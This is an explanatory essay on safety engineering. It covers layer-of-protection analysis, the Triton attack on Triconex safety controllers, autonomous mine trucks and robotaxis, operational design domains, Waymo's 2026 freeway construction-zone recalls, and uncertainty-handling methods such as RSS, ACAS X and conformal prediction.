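Engineers use layer-of-protection analysis (LOPA), which the fuel industry adopted after Buncefield, to decide which SIL a trip needs. They estimate how often an upset starts and multiply that by the probability that each independent safeguard fails. The gap between this result and the target gives the failure probability that the trip has to achieve (Chambers, 2020, *Comparison of a single initiating event verses a multiple initiating event approach*).

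Suppose the vessel's feed valve sticks open once in 10 years, or 0.1 times a year. The relief valve, which opens mechanically under pressure, fails 1 time in 100 when it is needed. An operator who hears the alarm fails to stop the feed in time on 1 occasion in 10. Without a trip, the vessel would burst 0.1 × 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.0001 times a year, or once in 10,000 years.

If the company's target is 0.000005 bursts a year (once in 200,000 years), the trip may fail on at most 0.000005 ÷ 0.0001 = 5% of demands, which is in the SIL 1 band. Without the operator, the frequency of bursts with no trip rises from 0.0001 to 0.001 a year, so the trip may fail on at most 0.5% of demands, which requires SIL 2.

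Without an operator, the plant needs a more reliable automatic trip. If the sensor and the shut-off valve each fail on 1 demand in 100, a simple trip fails on about 2% of demands, leaving aside the logic solver, which is usually much more reliable. That is good enough with an operator, but without one the limit is 0.5%. Three voting sensors and a second shut-off valve would cut failures to about 0.14% of demands, even if 5% of failures disable all the devices of one kind. The company could instead test the simple trip every three months, but that would only just meet the limit.

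Many analysts enter the operator's 1 in 10 chance of failure by habit, so the figure needs checking. HSL (2016), the laboratory of the Health and Safety Executive, noted that instrument and process-safety engineers usually carry out these studies, although many processes rely on operators for critical tasks. Estimating how a tired person will react to an alarm at 3 am takes different expertise. In the earlier example, help from the person on call failed to arrive 23 times in 100, which is too often to justify even a 1 in 10.

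The alarm must also be independent of the fault that causes the upset. If the feed valve sticks open because the control system's pressure sensor has frozen, and the alarm uses the same sensor, the alarm won't sound and the operator's response can't be credited. The trip then needs SIL 2 even if the control room is fully staffed. To prevent overestimates, IEC 61511 limits the credit for protection within the ordinary control system to a factor of 10.

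The combined risk can also exceed the target even when an analyst gets each line of the analysis right. Suppose a cooling failure, also expected once in 10 years, could burst the same vessel. If the analyst checks each cause separately against the full target, a trip that fails on 5% of demands passes both times, but the vessel will burst twice as often as the target allows. If the analyst adds the frequencies of the two causes first, they will find that the trip can fail on at most 2.5% of demands to meet the target.

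### The Triton attack

In 2017, attackers at a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia came close to defeating several supposedly independent safeguards at once. They moved from the company's office network into the plant's control network, then to the workstation engineers used to program the safety system. The plant's Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric, had a physical key switch that could block program changes, but someone had left it in the position that allowed them.

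The attackers' malware, Triton, gave them a hidden way to read and change the controllers' memory. Each controller had three processors and followed the majority, but this offered little protection because the attackers could send all three the same code. Staff blamed a shutdown in June on faulty equipment. In August, the processors' copies of the program failed a consistency check, and the controllers shut the plant down. Investigators then found the malware.

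The attackers' final aim is uncertain, but control of the safety system would have let them disable the trips before causing an emergency through the control system. In the case of the invented vessel, such an attack would cause the upset deliberately, silence the alarm and block the trip. Only the relief valve would still work, because it has no software or network connection, and the vessel would burst in 1 attack out of 100. The company cannot use the original target of once in 200,000 years to judge this risk, because attacks do not happen at random.

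Companies can lower the risk by keeping the key in the locked position, separating the networks, and letting data flow out of the safety system but not in. The draft of IEC 61508 requires engineers to consider malicious acts when they analyse hazards, and refers them to separate security standards for the defences.

### Driverless mine trucks

Mining companies have run driverless haul trucks commercially since 2008, first in Chile and Australia, and some of these trucks weigh several hundred tonnes when loaded. Because a moving machine creates hazards wherever it goes, ISO 17757, the international standard for autonomous earth-moving and mining machines, covers the whole operation as well as the machine: positioning, maps, obstacle detection, communications, supervision and access to the working area.

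A mine can create some of its protective layers by controlling the trucks' surroundings. Barriers and entry rules keep people out of the area where trucks drive themselves. Vehicles with drivers carry equipment that reports their position, and traffic software reserves a stretch of road for each truck. If something is still in the way, the truck should detect it with its own sensors and brake. Staff may also carry a radio button that stops nearby trucks.

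Several of these layers can share one radio network, so its failure could disable them together. As with the shut-off valve, the remedy is to make the truck stop whenever it loses a regular signal.

A truck, though, needs distance to reach its safe state, and how much depends on the ground. At 50 km/h, a truck that slows by 2 metres per second every second needs about 48 metres to stop once it starts braking. If rain halves its grip, it needs about 96 metres. A mine therefore has to adjust truck speeds and spacing to road conditions, or suspend driving, whereas a chemical plant's valve closes in much the same way in any weather.

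People who share the road with driverless trucks also need to know what the trucks are about to do. In 2014, a driverless truck in Western Australia collided with a water truck after turning across its path. The water truck's driver had not known the driverless truck's planned route. Mines can show drivers these routes and train everyone who enters the area. A robotaxi company cannot train every driver and pedestrian in a city, so it has to rely much more on the vehicle.

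### Artificial intelligence in industrial control

The part of IEC 61508 that deals with systematic failures is harder to apply to artificial intelligence (AI). Engineers can trace a conventional safety trip from its specification to each line of code. But a neural network learns its behaviour from examples rather than from written rules, so engineers can check much less of it this way.

Statistical evidence does not easily show that an AI system is safe enough for a railway. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* reports that AI models typically aim for 80% to 99% accuracy and concludes that this falls short of what railways require. The two measures are not directly comparable, because accuracy counts correct answers and the railway's figure counts dangerous failures per hour. But a system that makes one decision a second and gets 1% wrong makes 36 errors an hour. Even if only one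 error in a million were dangerous, the system would fail dangerously several thousand times as often as SIL 4 allows, which is less than once in 100 million hours.

ISO/IEC's technical report *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (TR 5469, 2024) distinguishes between using AI inside a safety function, using AI to help design one, and using a conventional safety function to protect equipment that AI controls. The third keeps control separate from protection, as the process industry does. The AI can run the plant, and a conventional trip limits what it can do. This works only if a simple device can recognise danger in time, which is harder for a vehicle on a road than for a pressure vessel.

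TR 5469 also sorts AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For class III, no adequate set of methods is known. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 covers class I software, but covers class II only in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. The draft lets companies assign a SIL to the hardware that runs class III software, but does not cover the software itself.

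IEC 61508 is being revised. Voting on the first part of the new edition closed on 13 November 2026, according to IEC (2026), and The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* page lists early 2027 as the expected publication date. The 2010 edition applies until then.

BSI, the British standards body, explains that experts in AI and functional safety are writing TS 22440 together. Part 1 will turn the themes of TR 5469 into requirements for use alongside existing safety standards, according to DIN's project notice *Artificial intelligence*. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*, which contains worked examples, was still a committee draft when the comment period closed in April 2026. A company that now wants to use class II software in a safety function therefore has little settled practice to follow.

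In December 2025, nine agencies from seven countries, including the US cybersecurity agency CISA, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies wrote that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in operational technology, because the models are not reliable enough and can invent plausible but false information.

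The advice still allows AI in plants. The agencies describe small predictive models that already run in local controllers, where they detect anomalies or help maintain a known safe state. The agencies place language models mainly in business systems, where the models work on data exported from the plant. They prefer this to giving the AI a permanent connection into the plant. Exporting the data instead also removes a route for an attack like Triton.

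CISA and its partners also advise companies to limit AI's active control of equipment when no person is in the loop, and to make sure any AI-run process can revert to conventional automation or manual control. Manual control is the weaker fallback. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails, and in the vessel example even a practised operator reduced the risk only tenfold.

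## How does a system know it has left the conditions it was designed for?

A robotaxi company cannot control a city the way a mining company controls its site, so it limits the conditions in which its cars drive. Engineers call these conditions the operational design domain. They include place, weather, speed, traffic and anything else that affects whether the system can do its job safely. Hawkins and colleagues call this the operational domain model, a term they also apply to ships, drones and indoor robots.

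Most of the evidence in an assurance case applies only inside the domain the system was designed for. Hawkins and colleagues therefore split the overall claim into two parts, that the system is safe enough inside the domain and that it stays safe enough if it ends up outside. When nobody is supervising the system, the second part usually depends on the system detecting that it has left the domain.

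### Writing a domain down

ISO 34503, the international standard for describing the domains of automated vehicles, sorts their attributes into three groups. Scenery covers roads, junctions and other structures, including temporary ones. Environmental conditions include weather, light and radio connections. Dynamic elements are the other road users and the vehicle's own movement. The domain of an invented urban shuttle could begin like this:

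| Group | Attribute | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenery | Place | A mapped 4 km loop in the town centre | Any other road |
| Scenery | Roadworks | Marked works that leave a lane at least 3 m wide | Narrower lanes, or diversions off the loop |
| Environmental conditions | Rain | Up to 10 mm an hour | Heavier rain, and any snow |
| Environmental conditions | Visibility | At least 100 m | Less than 100 m |
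| Environmental conditions | Connection | Working mobile data link | No link for more than 10 seconds |
| Dynamic elements | Road users | Cars, buses, cyclists, adults, children | Trams, horses |
| Dynamic elements | Shuttle's own speed | Up to 25 km/h | Above 25 km/h |

The table lists adults and children separately because they differ in ways that affect safety. Hawkins and colleagues give this example for a shuttle in a pedestrian area. They also describe an office robot whose domain includes "doors". If some of the doors are glass, the robot's laser sensor may not detect them, so the domain has to specify the material. But adding detail increases the number of combinations. Ten attributes with four possible values each make more than a million, far too many to test one by one.

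Real domains vary greatly in size. California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Testing Permit Holders* has listed WeRide for daytime driving in San Jose and Santa Clara, at up to 50 mph and in weather no worse than mildly bad. Waymo's domain is much wider. In a filing to California's Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) describes it as covering all types of road that a ride-hailing service can reach, including freeways, city streets and rural roads.

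A car designed for a narrow range of conditions has many limits to recognise. Widening the range reduces the number of limits but adds many more situations for the car to handle, and the developers are less likely to have thought of them all.

### Surprises inside the domain

Suppose two people carry a large mirror across the road in front of the shuttle. The rain, the visibility and the street are all within the limits, and the domain includes pedestrians. But the mirror reflects the shuttle's laser beams, so the shuttle detects an empty road where the mirror is. The shuttle is still inside its domain, but it has met a condition that nobody specified.

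A program that compares the weather with the system's written limits can detect a cloudburst, because a cloudburst breaks one of those limits. The same program could work perfectly and still raise no alarm about the mirror, which breaks none of them. If developers then add "no mirrors" to the list, the new limit covers only that case.

Hawkins and colleagues accept that nobody can list every scenario on an urban street. They want developers to leave out as few as possible by having people with varied experience review the list and by comparing it with what vehicles encounter in service. The system also has to cope with some events that nobody planned for.

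### Four ways to meet a boundary

For the limits that developers write down, Hawkins and colleagues list four cases to check: the system approaches the boundary of its operating domain from inside, crosses it outward, approaches it from outside, or re-enters the domain. In each case, recognition can go wrong through timing, accuracy or hysteresis, here meaning that the system holds on to an earlier conclusion too long or drops it too soon.

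The shuttle's rain limit shows how these errors arise. If the shuttle detects heavy rain only after passing the last safe stopping place, the detection is too late. If it mistakes spray from a lorry for a downpour, it stops unnecessarily, and a dirty sensor can make it miss real heavy rain. After it has stopped under a bridge, it may wrongly register that the rain has ended. If it treats the rain as over too quickly, it will set off again in every short lull.

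Some boundaries are hard to recognise even with good sensors. Rain can turn to sleet and then to snow with no clear moment of change, which matters for a farm robot that is allowed to work in rain but not in snow. Limits can also depend on each other. For example, a car may be allowed to drive in fog only by day and below a certain speed. A domain can also have gaps. Hawkins and colleagues describe tumour-detection software that is valid only for patients aged 40 to 45 and 65 to 85, because its developers had training data only for those ages. Tests can only sample boundaries this complicated, so the guidance suggests adding simulation and analysis.

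### Proxies and margins

A system often cannot measure a quantity that defines its domain, so it has to use a proxy. In one of the guidance's examples, a car's domain sets a maximum intensity of rain, and the car has a rain sensor that controls its windscreen wipers. The car treats the wipers' switch to rapid as the boundary of its domain. This is acceptable because the wipers switch in lighter rain than the domain's maximum, so the car reacts before it leaves its domain.

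Another example is a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h. The drone follows a simpler and stricter rule and flies only in winds below 12 km/h. The 3 km/h difference is a margin for error. Suppose its sensor can read 1 km/h too low, and the wind can rise by another 2 km/h while the drone averages its readings. The true wind could then be almost 15 km/h when the drone calculates just under 12, so the margin is just large enough. The margin also keeps the drone on the ground in winds of 13 km/h that it could handle.

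However, the simpler rule leaves out gusts. A steady wind of 11 km/h with gusts of 22 km/h would satisfy it and still break the original limit. The developers would have to show that such gusts don't occur where the drone flies, or keep a separate check for them.

A single threshold also causes problems when the wind speed fluctuates around it. Readings of 11.9, 12.1 and 11.8 km/h would take the drone out of its domain and back within seconds. Hawkins and colleagues suggest treating the system as outside its domain for a minimum time, and having it take longer to conclude that it has returned than that it has left. For example, the drone could land at 12 km/h and take off again only after five minutes below 10.

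### Crossing the boundary

The guidance's transition model has four possible states, based on whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously. The transitions between these states carry different risks.

| Before | After | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous, inside | Autonomous, outside | Higher risk, so it should not last long |
| Autonomous, inside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Safe if the handover works and is quick enough |
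| Autonomous, outside | Autonomous, inside | Lower risk, but developers must check how the system gets back |
| Autonomous, outside | Not autonomous, inside or outside | Should end the high-risk operation |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, inside | Normal |
| Not autonomous, inside or outside | Autonomous, outside | Should never happen, and points to an error |

A system can leave the conditions it was designed for without malfunctioning, as when a flash flood covers the road ahead. It can also recognise that it has reached the limit of those conditions when nobody is ready to take over.

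Hawkins and colleagues use the example of a ship to show that an unnecessary handover can be dangerous too. The ship steers itself where the channel is wide enough and hands control to the crew where it isn't. Steering through a narrow stretch may be beyond the ship's ability, but if it hands over control in a wide stretch, the crew may not be ready. On a channel of varying width it could have to hand over repeatedly, so a longer route through wider water may be safer.

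The model fits a robotaxi less well, because switching off autonomous driving leaves the car with no driver. The car's fallback determines whether switching off autonomous driving ends the danger.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

The mirror case has no written limit to measure against, so neither a margin nor a proxy helps. Developers can instead try to detect when a scene differs from the examples a neural network was trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection.

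A network that recognises objects gives each image a score for every category it was trained on. The simplest detector flags an image as unfamiliar if even the highest score is low. Other detectors use the network's features, the long list of numbers it converts each image into. They flag an image if its features are far from those of all the training images.

A network can fail to detect that a scene is unfamiliar because it is trained to tell its categories apart. It learns features that are useful for this and can ignore everything else, including whatever makes a new scene strange. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a network that has learned only to tell cats from dogs. It may confidently classify an aeroplane as one or the other if the picture happens to contain a feature that separates them. On the road,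 traffic lights being carried on a lorry have all the features of traffic lights, and the network may have learned no features that identify them as cargo.

The system can also mistake familiar inputs for new ones. A cyclist half hidden by a van may get low scores even if the training images contained thousands of cyclists, because the network may be unsure which familiar category fits. Li and colleagues found that larger models, more data and training on sample outliers did not remove these errors, because the network still learns a different task from detecting new inputs.

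Detectors make far more errors when unfamiliar images resemble familiar ones. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) tested detectors on a standard network that recognises 1,000 kinds of object. Given one familiar and one unfamiliar image, the best detector that didn't require retraining the network picked out the unfamiliar one about 96% of the time when it was very different from the familiar images, but less than 80% of the time when it was similar. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. Roads produce many of these harder cases, because a dangerous scene often differs from an ordinary one in a single detail.

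False alarms are also a problem because unfamiliar scenes are rare. Suppose the shuttle passes 10,000 scenes a day, 10 of them unfamiliar. If its detector catches 8 of those 10 but also raises an alarm at 5% of ordinary scenes, it will raise about 500 false alarms a day, or more than 60 for each real one. The shuttle can't stop for every alarm, but it might be able to slow down slightly.

### Waymo's freeway record in 2026

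Waymo's cars had trouble on freeways with ordinary things such as cones, signs and police cars. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the US road safety regulator, records that on 11 April one car drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone in Phoenix, and that five more did the same on 19 April. Waymo restricted its freeway driving until it had improved how the cars got information about closures and responded to them.

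On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into freeway lanes under construction. According to SFist (2026), a passenger wrote that his car sped up to highway speed among construction trucks while police chased it. Waymo paused freeway rides in the Bay Area, Los Angeles, Phoenix and Miami. It said at the time that its cars safely passed through construction zones more than 10,000 times a day.

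Waymo then recalled 3,871 vehicles. A recall can amount to a formal notice and a software update when a company owns its whole fleet. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them priority over other hazards and slow the car when it might be in one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures and let remote staff help more if a car entered a zone. It began resuming freeway operations on 25 June, and according to Sataua, passenger rides gradually returned in late July.

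The incidents continued in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco.

The next day, a Waymo car met a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that in a traffic break, police cars with their lights on weave slowly across all lanes to hold traffic back, often so crews can clear debris or a crash ahead. The Waymo tried to pass the police cars and briefly drove on the shoulder. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that an officer swerved in front of it to make it slow down.

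Waymo updated its software that same day to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes". In *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, Wilkins (2026) writes that three days later, on 9 November, three more cars entered lanes that cones marked as closed.

On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any freeway in the state. The department called Waymo's freeway operations an "imminent hazard" because the cars kept entering zones with workers and equipment, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in its other markets, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin, but continued to test on freeways with specialists at the wheel.

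On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for intersections where a person directs traffic by hand. Rivers puts the affected fleet at 4,488 vehicles. The hand-signal recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had completed the software fix for hand signals on 6 November but was still working on a remedy for closed lanes when it filed.

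Waymo replied that the freeway construction incidents had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it was working with the DMV to return. Potter quotes the company as calling them "largely isolated incidents". Waymo described the recalls as standard steps in refining its technology and also points to crash rates well below those of human drivers. Those rates may be accurate, but they do not address the DMV's concern that an earlier fix had failed to keep cars away from road workers.

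### Which boundary failures were these?

Waymo's approved domain includes freeways. *DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA* (2026) reports that the DMV's conditions for a return also treat construction zones as something the cars must handle within their domain. A car approaching the cones was therefore still inside its domain, but it had to detect the cones' smaller boundary on the spot and stay out of the closed lane.

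The failure in Phoenix was one of accuracy, because Waymo's cars did not recognise the closure signs and so missed a real boundary as they approached it. The closures were planned, so Waymo could also have marked them in advance, and the cars would not have needed to recognise the signs.

The Bay Area entries in May are harder to classify because Waymo said that failing to recognise the zone, giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both had played a part. A car that recognised the cones but drove between them to avoid something else would have needed different priorities rather than better recognition. The closed-lane recall in November is ambiguous in the same way, since the passage Wilkins quotes gives the cause as "improperly recognizing and failing to avoid" closed lanes.

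The traffic break comes closest to a condition that was inside the domain but that nobody had specified. There were no cones, and the boundary was a group of moving police cars. Hogan had never heard of a traffic break when he first encountered one, but he slowed down and stayed behind the police. Still, traffic breaks are common enough in California that Waymo could have included them in its scenarios. The published accounts do not show whether the software failed to recognise the police cars or recognised them and tried to overtake.

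At the intersection, the car first responded correctly to the officer directing traffic by hand. Rivers describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped, which suggests a hysteresis error, in which the car dropped the officer's instruction too soon after losing sight of the officer.

Waymo's flood recall earlier in the year shows another gap between detection and response. According to NHTSA (2026), the software could slow a car down for standing water and then drive into it. Slowing suggests the car had detected something unusual. As an interim measure, Waymo tightened the weather limits on where its cars could drive.

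The freeway pause works the same way. It replaces a boundary that the cars could not recognise reliably with one that they can, because a map shows which roads are freeways but may not show cones put out that evening. The drawback is that it also rules out every freeway trip without roadworks.

A road test before launch could easily have missed the closed-lane problem. The California DMV requires developers of most driverless vehicles to complete at least 50,000 autonomous test miles throughout the intended domain before they apply to deploy them. At half a million rides a week, Waymo gave nearly 3 million rides in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. If 1 ride in 20 had included 10 miles of freeway, the fleet would have entered a closed lane about once every 130,000 freeway miles. At that rate, a company could drive all 50,000 test miles on freeways and still have about a two-in-three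 chance of never entering a closed lane.

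## How should a system act on ambiguous or missing information?

A car can lack information about its surroundings even when it is well inside its operational design domain. A parked van may hide the pavement, or a shape in the rain could be a plastic bag or a dog. The software can't wait until it is certain, because the car keeps moving, and braking unnecessarily can also cause a crash. Designers can make the car prepare for the worst that could reasonably happen, or make it weigh each possibility by its probability. Both approaches depend on assumptions that can be wrong and can make the car too cautious to be useful.

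### Unsafe with nothing broken

ISO 21448, the companion to ISO 26262, exists because a car can be dangerous even when nothing in it is faulty. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module that fails to identify objects under certain conditions. The car can hit an object the module misses even though no hardware has failed. Engineers applying ISO 26262 may have concluded that ordinary quality management was enough for this module.

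*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) defines safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF) as the absence of unreasonable risk from "functional insufficiencies". An insufficiency exists when the specification leaves something out, such as the mirror that two people carried in front of the shuttle, or when a component performs too poorly, as the perception module does. The standard also covers foreseeable misuse and remote assistance that can affect the vehicle's decisions, but not cyberattacks.

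The standard divides scenarios into four areas, shown here with examples for the shuttle.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Area 1: a pedestrian crosses in daylight and the shuttle stops | Area 2: developers know that low sun blinds the camera |
| Unknown | Area 4: the shuttle would cope with a scene that nobody has considered | Area 3: nobody has thought of the mirror |

Developers try to shrink areas 2 and 3. When a test reveals the mirror problem, it moves from area 3 to area 2, and a better sensor can then move it to area 1. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) automates part of the search for area 3 scenarios by having AI agents create layouts for a simulated robot. If the robot breaks a safety limit in one of them, engineers have a new scenario to work on.

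Nobody can prove that area 3, the set of unknown hazardous scenarios, is empty. Developers therefore have to show that the remaining risk from these scenarios meets a criterion set in advance, and they have to monitor vehicles in service, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) explains. They also need rules for how a vehicle should behave when it lacks information.

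### A safe following distance

*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposed a set of such rules, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. No car can rule out every crash, since a car with traffic on all sides can do nothing if its neighbours swerve into it. RSS therefore aims to ensure that the car never causes a crash, as long as other road users stay within reasonable limits.

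Each rule pairs a condition that the car can check now with a "proper response" for when the condition stops holding, according to *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (2022). For a car following another, the condition is a minimum gap:

d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − w² / 2B

- d is the minimum safe gap, or zero if the formula gives a negative number.
- v is the speed of the rear car and w the speed of the front car.
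- ρ is the rear car's response time.
- a is the most that the rear car might accelerate during that time.
- b is the least braking that the rear car will then apply.
- B is the hardest braking to expect from the front car.

The first two terms give the distance the rear car covers before it starts to brake. The third is the rear car's braking distance, and the last is the front car's braking distance, which reduces the gap the rear car needs.

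Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car may accelerate at 2 m/s² during its 0.5-second response time, and then brakes at 4 m/s². The front car brakes at 8 m/s² at most. The gap is then 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40 metres.

If the gap falls below this figure, the rear car must brake at 4 m/s² or more after its half-second delay. The formula ensures that the rear car stops in time even if the front car brakes as hard as it can. The rear car is therefore safe until the gap is long enough again or it has stopped, and the same argument applies the next time the gap gets too short. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verified this rule and the equivalent one for cars driving towards each other.

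The required gap depends heavily on B, the hardest braking assumed for the front car. If the front car could stop instantly, the gap would have to be 65 metres. If the designers assumed that it never brakes harder than 4 m/s², 15 metres would do, but any driver who braked harder could cause a crash that the proof had ruled out. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set these values, because a stricter assumption makes the car safer but harder to use in normal traffic.

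### Blind corners

The formula needs the other car's position and speed, which are unknown if a building hides that car. A simple precaution is to drive slowly enough to stop within the visible stretch of road. With 20 metres of clear view, a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking of 6 m/s², the speed v must satisfy 0.5v + v²/12 ≤ 20. The maximum speed is about 12.8 m/s, or 46 km/h.

This protects against a stationary obstacle. If another car could be coming the other way at the same speed, with the same brakes and response time, each has only 10 metres to stop, so the limit falls to about 8.4 m/s (30 km/h).

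However slowly a car pulls out of a side road, a vehicle hidden from view could be approaching fast enough to hit it. RSS therefore lets the car assume a maximum speed for hidden vehicles. It also lets the car assume that a pedestrian hidden behind a parked vehicle won't run out in front of it. These assumptions keep traffic moving, but a car could follow every rule and still hit a child who did run out, and RSS would not hold the car responsible.

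Hidden road users have caused real collisions. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (Nyberg, Gautier and Tumova, 2026) describes three involving Waymo cars in 2023 and 2024. A city bus had hidden a car in the first, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist in the second, and an SUV had hidden another car in the third. The injuries were minor, and the reports assigned no blame.

### Where the limits come from

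IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the minimum set of things developers must make assumptions about when they model other road users. Under the standard, developers should expect only what experience makes "reasonably foreseeable", rather than expecting people beside the road to jump into it at any moment (IEEE, *Overview of P2846*, 2022). A companion document, IEEE 3321, helps developers find and justify values for those assumptions.

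The standard leaves out errors in perception and prediction, and IEEE's working group states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the overall system. These exclusions matter because the guarantee depends on the accuracy of the assumed limits and the measurements. In the example above, suppose the front car is travelling at 18 m/s but the sensors measure 20 m/s. The rear car then keeps a gap of 40 metres when it needs 45.

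*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) raises a related objection about road conditions. If the rear car is on a patch of ice and can brake at only 1 m/s², while the front car is on dry tarmac, the safe gap grows from 40 to about 206 metres. A car that always allowed for ice could hardly drive in traffic, but one that assumed a dry road would lose its safety guarantee when it reached ice.

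Designers can apply the worst-case approach to measurements as well. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses a "perception contract", which specifies all the true states that could have produced a given reading. The controller acts on the riskiest of them. If a camera measures a gap of 40 metres to the vehicle ahead and can be wrong by 3, the car behaves as if the gap were 37. The paper proves that this keeps the system safe if the perception software meets the contract, so the proof doesn't apply when the camera misses the vehicle altogether.

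### Weighing the possibilities in ACAS X

Aircraft collision-avoidance systems must advise pilots in the last minute before a possible collision, when it is often unclear what the other aircraft will do. A system that prepared for every possible move would raise constant alarms, and pilots would stop trusting it. The established system, TCAS, projects both aircraft forward in a straight line and applies a long list of rules. If it is very unsure of the other aircraft's track, it gives no avoidance advice. TCAS has also produced too many unnecessary alerts as airspace has become busier.

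Its successor, ACAS X, handles uncertainty in two stages (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*). Before any flight, a computer builds a table of the expected penalty for each piece of advice in each situation. For vertical advice, a situation consists of the difference in altitude, the two climb rates, the previous advice and the time until the aircraft are too close horizontally. The computer works backwards from a collision and, at each earlier moment, averages over how both aircraft might move and how quickly the pilot might respond. The penalty is large for a collision and small for giving, strengthening or reversing advice.

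In flight, the tracking software supplies a set of possible situations, each with a probability. For each piece of advice, ACAS X multiplies the table's penalty for each situation by the probability of that situation and adds the results. It then chooses the advice with the lowest total. The following penalties are invented.

| Advice | Cost if the other aircraft is above | Cost if it is below | Average if 60% likely to be above | Average if 90% likely to be above |
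|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb | 50 | 2 | 30.8 | 45.2 |
| Descend | 2 | 50 | 21.2 | 6.8 |
| None yet | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |

At 60%, the pilot should wait, because a little more tracking data will probably settle the question, but at 90% the pilot should descend. The real table produces the same pattern when two aircraft are at nearly the same altitude. It also gives no advice when a collision is too close for climbing or descending to prevent it.

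*Adaptive Stress Testing* (2018) reports simulations in which ACAS X had 17% to 54% fewer near mid-air collisions than TCAS, depending on the set of encounters. A near mid-air collision occurs when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally.

ACAS X keeps the average penalty low if aircraft and pilots behave roughly as its model predicts, but it does not guarantee that it will prevent a collision in any particular encounter. Developers used encounter models based on nine months of radar data covering much of the continental United States. When there is too little data, as there may be for new types of aircraft, developers have to rely on expert judgement. The method also assumes that all uncertainty will disappear after the next step, so it never recommends a manoeuvre just to gather more information.

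Developers therefore tested more than the calculation. They flew 279 scripted encounters, then used the system across the United States for nine months, which led them to change some alerts and adjust the tracking software. They spent 15 months repeatedly simulating and tuning the system to balance safety against unnecessary alerts.

### Error bounds from past errors

ACAS X needs trustworthy probabilities, which a neural network that predicts pedestrians' movements may not provide. Conformal prediction gets around this by measuring how wrong the network has been before. Suppose developers want to know where a pedestrian will be in two seconds:

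1. They collect 99 cases that the network was not trained on and measure the error of each prediction.
2. They sort the errors from smallest to largest.
3. To be right at least 95% of the time, they take the 95th error, because 95% of 99 + 1 is 95. Suppose it is 1.4 metres.
4. The car then stays clear of a circle with a radius of 1.4 metres around each predicted position.

The next error will be 1.4 metres or less with a probability of at least 95%. This holds for any network, although a poor one will have a larger circle. The old and new errors must be exchangeable, meaning that their order doesn't affect their joint probability. Roughly speaking, the new case must be as typical as the old ones.

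Even then, 95% is an average over all cases. If 1 pedestrian in 20 is a running child, the bound could fail for every running child and still hold 95% of the time. The 95% also applies to one prediction at a time. With ten pedestrians and independent errors, there is about a 40% chance that at least one will be outside their circle.

The guarantee no longer holds when conditions change. *When Environments Shift* (2026) lists traffic density, visibility and social norms as possible causes. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) explains that the system can also invalidate its own bound, because new safety margins change how it moves and therefore which errors occur. For instance, if a car starts to pass closer to pedestrians, they may step aside in ways the old data did not include. Both papers use robust versions that allow for such changes by making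 the bound more cautious. But developers then have to assume how large the change can be, which is also the main difficulty with RSS.

### The cost of caution

Drivers call it phantom braking when a car brakes suddenly for no visible reason. If everyone kept the RSS distance, it would be a nuisance but rarely dangerous. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that a car at 30 m/s needs about 45 metres to stop even with very strong brakes, and that motorway drivers commonly follow much closer than that.

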